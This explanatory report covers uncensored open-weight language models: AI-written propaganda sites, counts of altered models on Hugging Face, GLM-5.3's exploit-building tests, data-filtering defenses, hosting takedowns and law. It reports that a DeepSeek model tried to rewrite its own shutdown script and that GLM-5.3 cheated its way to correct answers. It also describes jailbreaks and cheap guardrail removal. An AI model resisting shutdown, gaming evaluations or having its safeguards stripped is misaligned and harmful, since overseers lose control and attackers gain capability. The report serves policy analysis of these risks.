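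Marcus and Crovitz's 2023 warning held up well as a forecast of how many AI-written news sites would appear. They imagined hundreds, and a single network built that many in a year. Their fear about elections is harder to confirm. Recorded Future considers CopyCop's influence significant because its targeted stories regularly attract real readers and have sometimes entered mainstream political debate. But stories can attract attention without changing votes. And if people wrote those stories, the chatbot can't be credited with their success.

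The uncensored model seems to add even less risk, since a guarded chatbot will usually rewrite a news article, and ChatGPT had produced far worse material for NewsGuard. CopyCop mainly gained independence from AI companies. A company that runs a closed model can detect misuse and cut off the user, but AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that developers permanently lose such options once they release the weights. The drawback for CopyCop was lower quality. Recorded Future thinks the altered model probably follows instructions less reliably, which would help explain the stray remarks that exposed the network.

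### Cybercrime and the count of 11,598 models

Since 2023, attention has shifted toward crime. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked for uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, and for services that use them. They could not run hundreds of thousands of models, so they mapped how 17,104 of them were related, for example which had been trained on the same data or derived from the same parent. They had already labeled 1,218 as uncensored, and a program used those labels to infer the status of the rest, bringing the total of uncensored models to 11,598. The team checked a random sample of 84 and found that all were uncensored by its definition, so the true error rate is probably below 4 percent.

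Lin and colleagues count any model without proper safeguards as uncensored, whether or not someone removed the safeguards. The most downloaded model on their list, with more than 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that never had any moderation. Developers build all kinds of chatbots from base models, including well-guarded ones, so those downloads are very weak evidence of criminal use.

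Other counts measure different things. Sokhansanj's figure of 8,608 is the number of Hugging Face repositories, each usually holding one model, found by searching for words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "roleplay". It misses altered models with discreet names and probably includes some whose refusals nobody changed. Michigan Public reports over 6,000 models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, but this covers only models altered by one method. Differences between these totals therefore don't show growth or decline. The rise from 600 to 6,000 is more informative because both figures refer to the same method.

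Lin and colleagues also searched seven directories of AI tools and found 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models. They found another 229 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. Three underground forums had 32 listings related to such models, and experienced users there showed newcomers how to build cheap alternatives to the chatbots sold to criminals.

These measurements don't show how often people use uncensored models for crime. Lin and colleagues class erotic role-play and erotic storytelling as cybercriminal activities, alongside hacking and writing malicious code, though sexual fiction about adults is legal in many countries. The GitHub applications mostly offered general uncensored chat. The forum listings are better evidence of criminal interest, but there were only 32, and a listing doesn't show that anyone carried out an attack.

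### GLM-5.3

The strongest evidence of marginal risk concerns a model that nobody had to alter first. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reports tests of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which five months earlier had given only trusted defenders access to its own Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at building exploits. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in software to make it do something its makers did not intend, such as giving an attacker control of the computer.

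GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview at exploiting software flaws in Anthropic's tests, which Vonk (2026) summarizes in *Open weights, no brakes*. It built a complete exploit for a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. In a harder test with 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 gained full control in 4 percent and Mythos Preview in 6 percent, while GLM-5.3's predecessor and an earlier Claude model scored zero. An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day. With less than an hour of the researcher's attention, it found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

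In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its guardrails between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude. Vonk puts the cost of removing the guardrails altogether at about $1,200. Those of the previous model, GLM-5.2, were even easier to get past. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks with possible dangerous uses that SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave it. CAISI, the American government's center for testing AI, also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits. An uncensored copy adds little to what users can get from an original model that refuses so few requests.

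Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Zhipu's, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger of open ones. But other testers also rated GLM-5.3 highly. Fasano and colleagues cite a CAISI assessment, published 12 days before their own, that ranked it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Zhipu itself had advertised the ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the company trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws and at first gave only selected security partners access. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a reason to treat the scores with caution. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models, found that GLM-5.3 could carry out attacks with several stages, but that it broke its instructions in separate evaluations.

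The marginal risk here is much clearer than for CopyCop. Before GLM-5.3, outsiders could not download a model with this level of skill, and the closed models that had it came with restrictions. Defenders also gain from the release because they can use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge this but conclude that the weak safeguards significantly increase what attackers can do.

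Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Zhipu released the weights. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker ran on a private machine. The tests show what GLM-5.3 can do, but how often criminals use it is still unknown.

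### Extremist use and sexual abuse material

Evidence on extremists' use of these models is almost entirely anecdotal. Michigan Public reports that someone in a chat room supporting the Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. The Counter Extremism Project, which monitors such groups, found the message. Nobody has shown that the claim was true, that the AI's answer was correct, or that the person could not have found the information elsewhere. In April 2026, researchers at NCITE demonstrated altered models to members of Congress, one of whom called it frightening how easily people could get them. Like Sokhansanj's test, such a demonstration shows that a model will answer, but it does not show that terrorists have become more capable.

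Altered models can also encourage users in a way that search engines do not. This worries NCITE's Samuel Hunter, who described such models responding to a bomb plan with cheerful praise. No one knows how often such praise pushes anyone toward violence.

Lin and colleagues found that people used uncensored models for erotic role-play, some of it involving children, but their totals for applications do not separate role-play about children from role-play about adults. They studied only language models, and Sokhansanj also excluded image generators as out of scope, while noting that people routinely use them to make pornographic images and fraudulent deepfakes. Image generators are usually smaller than chatbots and therefore easier to alter and run at home, so restricting uncensored chatbots would not address much of this problem.

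According to Michigan Public, people have also used popular chatbots with guardrails to generate deepfake sexual abuse material and to plan mass violence. The risk that an uncensored model adds should therefore be measured against guardrails that sometimes fail, which makes it smaller than it would be if guardrails always worked.

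## Who can set limits once a model's weights are public

The company behind a closed chatbot can tighten its guardrails for every user at once. Nobody can do that to a model that people have already downloaded, so any limits have to be set another way. The best time to set them is before the developer publishes the weights.

### Before release

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can put filters around the model, but anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without them. In tests by Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12 percent of the time with such filters and 40 percent of the time without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

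Trained refusals come with the weights, but people can easily remove them because the model retains the knowledge they were meant to withhold. Some researchers have therefore tried to keep models from learning dangerous material at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, then discarded any training document that contained at least two of those terms. This removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. In a less strict version, a second program reviewed the documents flagged in the final phase and restored those it classified as harmless.

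The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on either the filtered or the unfiltered text. The filtered models knew much less about the targeted biology but did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

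A filtered model can still use dangerous information that it gets from a prompt or a search tool. No defense that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) later examined the same models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and concluded that the models' resistance to tampering was an artifact of how the weights happened to be represented. Their experiments covered only a few training runs, but the results are a good reason not to treat filtering as a guarantee.

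Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than filtering and suppressed unwanted knowledge during the original training. They used medical text as a stand-in for dangerous material. Bringing a suppressed model with a billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered one took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. The result is promising, but the model was small, and the objection that Rosati and colleagues raise might apply too.

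Developers of specialized biological models already rely on filtering training data. Evo 2, for example, was trained on genetic data that excluded viruses able to infect humans, other animals or plants. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that nobody had measured how well this safeguard survives fine-tuning in such models, and sets out to do so.

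Even if filtering works, it suits weapons knowledge much better than political falsehood. Instructions for a biological weapon are specialized, appear in few documents, and are hard for a novice to work out. A false story about an election requires only fluent writing and some familiarity with politics, abilities a developer can't remove without ruining the model. The operator can also type an invented lie into the prompt, where filtering has no effect. Hacking falls in between because it requires obscure technical knowledge but also the programming skill that most customers want.

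A developer can also decide not to publish the weights. On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek announced that it would approve a model's online service and the release of its weights separately, so a model could be approved for one but not the other. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes the policy as conditions for future releases. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available to download and with the leading closed models.

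That comparison is close to a test of marginal risk. Under such a test, the least cautious developer can end up setting the standard for everyone, because once one company has released a dangerous model, a similar release by another adds less risk.

### Hugging Face's rules

After release, the site that hosts the weights, usually Hugging Face, has the most control. Hugging Face had over 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to AI Forensics (2026), a European watchdog. That is far too many for people to inspect one by one.

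Hugging Face's content policy prohibits material "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as well as attempts to generate malicious code. ConductAtlas archived this wording in May 2026 in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. People must take steps to reduce the risk of misuse before uploading anything that could generate child sexual abuse material or support for terrorism. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, and ConductAtlas notes that users can complain about its decisions.

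Hugging Face therefore has plenty of authority, but the word "designed" leaves a large gap, because an uncensored model may write malicious code for anyone who asks, even if its maker wanted it for fiction. The company has also preferred to limit its own involvement. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), it encouraged users and model makers to settle conflicts between themselves and promised to intervene "only when necessary".

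*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published in November by the AI news site Transformer, examines how the company applies the policy. It reports that in early October Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. Another altered GLM-5.3 by the same creator stayed up, although users must accept conditions before downloading it. Hugging Face also left up other developers' models that openly advertised offensive use, including one whose makers said they had tested it at producing ransomware. The company did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

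The obvious difference between the two GLM-5.3 versions is the label, though they may differ in ways Stokel-Walker does not describe. A rule that depends on labels is easy to apply but equally easy to evade. Banning every altered model would prevent that evasion, but it would also take away models that people use for fiction or security research. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work inside a model, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could alter a model themselves, but thinks offering altered models to everyone is a different matter.

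Selective enforcement can also become political. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the company had removed several models that imitated China's leader singing, but still hosted similar models of Joe Biden.

### What one takedown achieves

A takedown removes one copy of a model, so its effect depends on how many others exist. In September 2026, the research company 10a Labs published the most detailed count so far, *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, which covers models that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. The team searched for 55 telltale terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything that known prolific makers had published. This produced 17,727 candidates, which GPT-5 sorted into categories.

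The result was 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, which take up less memory and so can run on an ordinary computer. Three accounts had published 52 percent of the copies.

These figures are approximate. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting against human judgment, and 10a Labs did not measure how many models its search missed. It counted Hugging Face pages, some of which may be duplicates, and left out other hosting sites and private collections.

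If Hugging Face removes one original, an average of 2.4 compressed copies remain elsewhere. The number varies widely. Other people had made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, more than nine for each, and without that producer the average is about 1.9.

Removing an account that makes copies has a wider effect. One of the three largest such accounts disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected data for its survey, and its 936 copies were 11 percent of all those surveyed. But these accounts mostly repackage other people's models, so the originals can survive and someone else can compress them again. 10a Labs says the 936 models still circulate as copies elsewhere, though it gives no later count. Even if all three accounts vanished, 3,959 compressed copies would remain on Hugging Face, and people would still have any they had saved on their own computers.

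Such removals could still make uncensored models harder for casual users to find. 10a Labs considers the copiers the bottleneck in the supply, because so few of them make so many of the copies. The removals would hurt other users too, since one of the three accounts mostly publishes compressed versions of ordinary models.

Developers published about 89 original models a month in the 22 months before Weidmann released his program for removing refusals, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. Michigan Public reports that Weidmann is working to keep the program available if hosting sites take down altered models.

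Under pressure from payment processors, the model-sharing site Civitai banned image-generation models made to imitate real people. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

### Applications, platforms and users

Many people encounter an uncensored model through an application that someone else has built. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use such models, recommend them or select them by default. Hartford's Dolphin family powers 499 of these, or 30 percent, mainly because it is convenient to use: a popular service for running models at home offers Dolphin by default. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 a month by late 2025. That growth began before the surge in new models, so ease of use probably mattered more than the number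 of models available.

10a Labs classed 25 percent of the 1,643 applications as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or writing malware. That share is not specific to Dolphin. 10a Labs classed the other 75 percent as ambiguous, meaning they could serve lawful or harmful purposes. The survey had no category for harmless applications, although many were general chatbots or tools for processing documents, so the 75 percent is weak evidence of bad intent.

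GitHub can restrict an application's code but rarely does. It says its restrictions on code with both good and bad uses are temporary where feasible.

Someone who offers an uncensored model as an online service can put some guardrails back. In September 2026, Sun Media reported on an American start-up that sells access to an altered GLM-5.3 for tasks such as offensive security work. The service still does not produce text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm. A company with customers is also easier for regulators to find than someone running a model at home.

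Many people run models on their own servers, outside any large company's control. The security firms SentinelOne and Censys studied thousands of these installations over 293 days, according to Aaj TV's *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*. They found hundreds with the guardrails removed, Vicens reported for Reuters in an article of the same title. Criminals could also take over these servers and use them to send spam or write phishing messages, so the person misusing a model is not always its owner.

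A social media platform can act on published output, for example by deleting a fake account, without knowing which model produced it. This is most useful against campaigns that need an audience, like CopyCop's. Platforms can do nothing about output that stays private, such as a plan for an attack. The provider of a closed model can sometimes step in earlier. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites, which Anthropic's rules forbid.

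Criminal law applies to users whatever software they use, and can also apply to people who distribute a harmful tool. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* explains that sharing sexual images of people without their consent is illegal in the United States and Britain. Neither country had explicitly banned distributing tools that make such images, though Britain had passed a law to do so that was not yet in force.

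Detection is the harder problem. NCITE (2026) describes conversations with a model on someone's own computer as untraceable by anyone, including the police. That is slightly overstated. Investigators who seize the computer may find the model and saved conversations, but by then they already have a suspect.

### The dispute over open weights

Supporters of open weights think the benefits justify these gaps in control. In 2024, NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, listed several: more people can take part in AI research, a few large companies have less control of the market, and users can keep their data private. The agency also warned of deliberate misuse and unclear accountability.

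Hugging Face saw another benefit in July 2026, after an attacker used an AI agent to break into its systems. Guardrails on commercial models blocked the company's requests for help analyzing the attack, so it used Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). This is good evidence that refusals can hinder defenders, though it supports access to open-weight models more than altering them.

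Many in the industry oppose early restrictions on open-weight models. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that more than 270 organizations had signed a letter against them by August 3. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, goes further in *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026), arguing that open weights should have a legal safe harbor.

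The International AI Safety Report of 2026 recommends that developers test a model's potential for harm before release. It adds that hosting sites can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. But it acknowledges that features useful in medicine or research can also cause harm, and that it is hard to tell legitimate use from malicious use once the weights are public.

NCITE showed altered models to members of Congress at a closed briefing on April 22, 2026, where the lawmakers typed their own requests. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. The committee reprinted Politico's account as *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026). NCITE had also asked a guarded model and an altered one for a plan to attack celebrations of America's 250th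 anniversary. The guarded model refused, and the altered one gave instructions.

Politico says the briefing was for all House members, while NCITE says it was for the committee's 33 members. NCITE returned on September 1 for a larger event, where a congressional staffer asked a chatbot whether to carry out the attack it had just planned, and it answered yes. NCITE's April comparison was with a chatbot that refused, not with a search engine.

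### What the law covers

As Sun Media notes, no American federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models, so a person who removes them breaks no such rule. In August 2026, the White House prepared a voluntary process for checking the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the process would not apply to open-weight models. Hess (2026) described the exemption in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* as covering models made by American companies.

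Congress is considering both restrictions on AI models and support for open-source ones. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would legally require AI firms to take care to avoid harm, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The government could use the power to block models to stop a developer from publishing weights, but not to recall weights that people already had. Another bill would promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

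The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, though it exempts most open-source models from some of them. A person who alters a model can also become a provider, but under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, this normally happens only if the alteration takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so these duties will rarely apply to the maker of an uncensored model.

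European regulators may have more influence over the host. AI Forensics found that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt, and that only 3 percent of the tools it examined had any moderation (Stan, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, 2026). The findings prompted scrutiny from regulators in the EU and Britain, according to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026).

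Much of the supply of uncensored models now depends on decisions in China. Of the new uncensored models and copies that 10a Labs found, 1 percent were based on Chinese models in early 2024, but roughly half were by mid-2025. In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for more open-source AI and also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. In October the government proposed export controls that could restrict the release of open models, according to The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026). Such controls could reduce the supply of new models to alter, but people abroad would keep the ones they had already downloaded.
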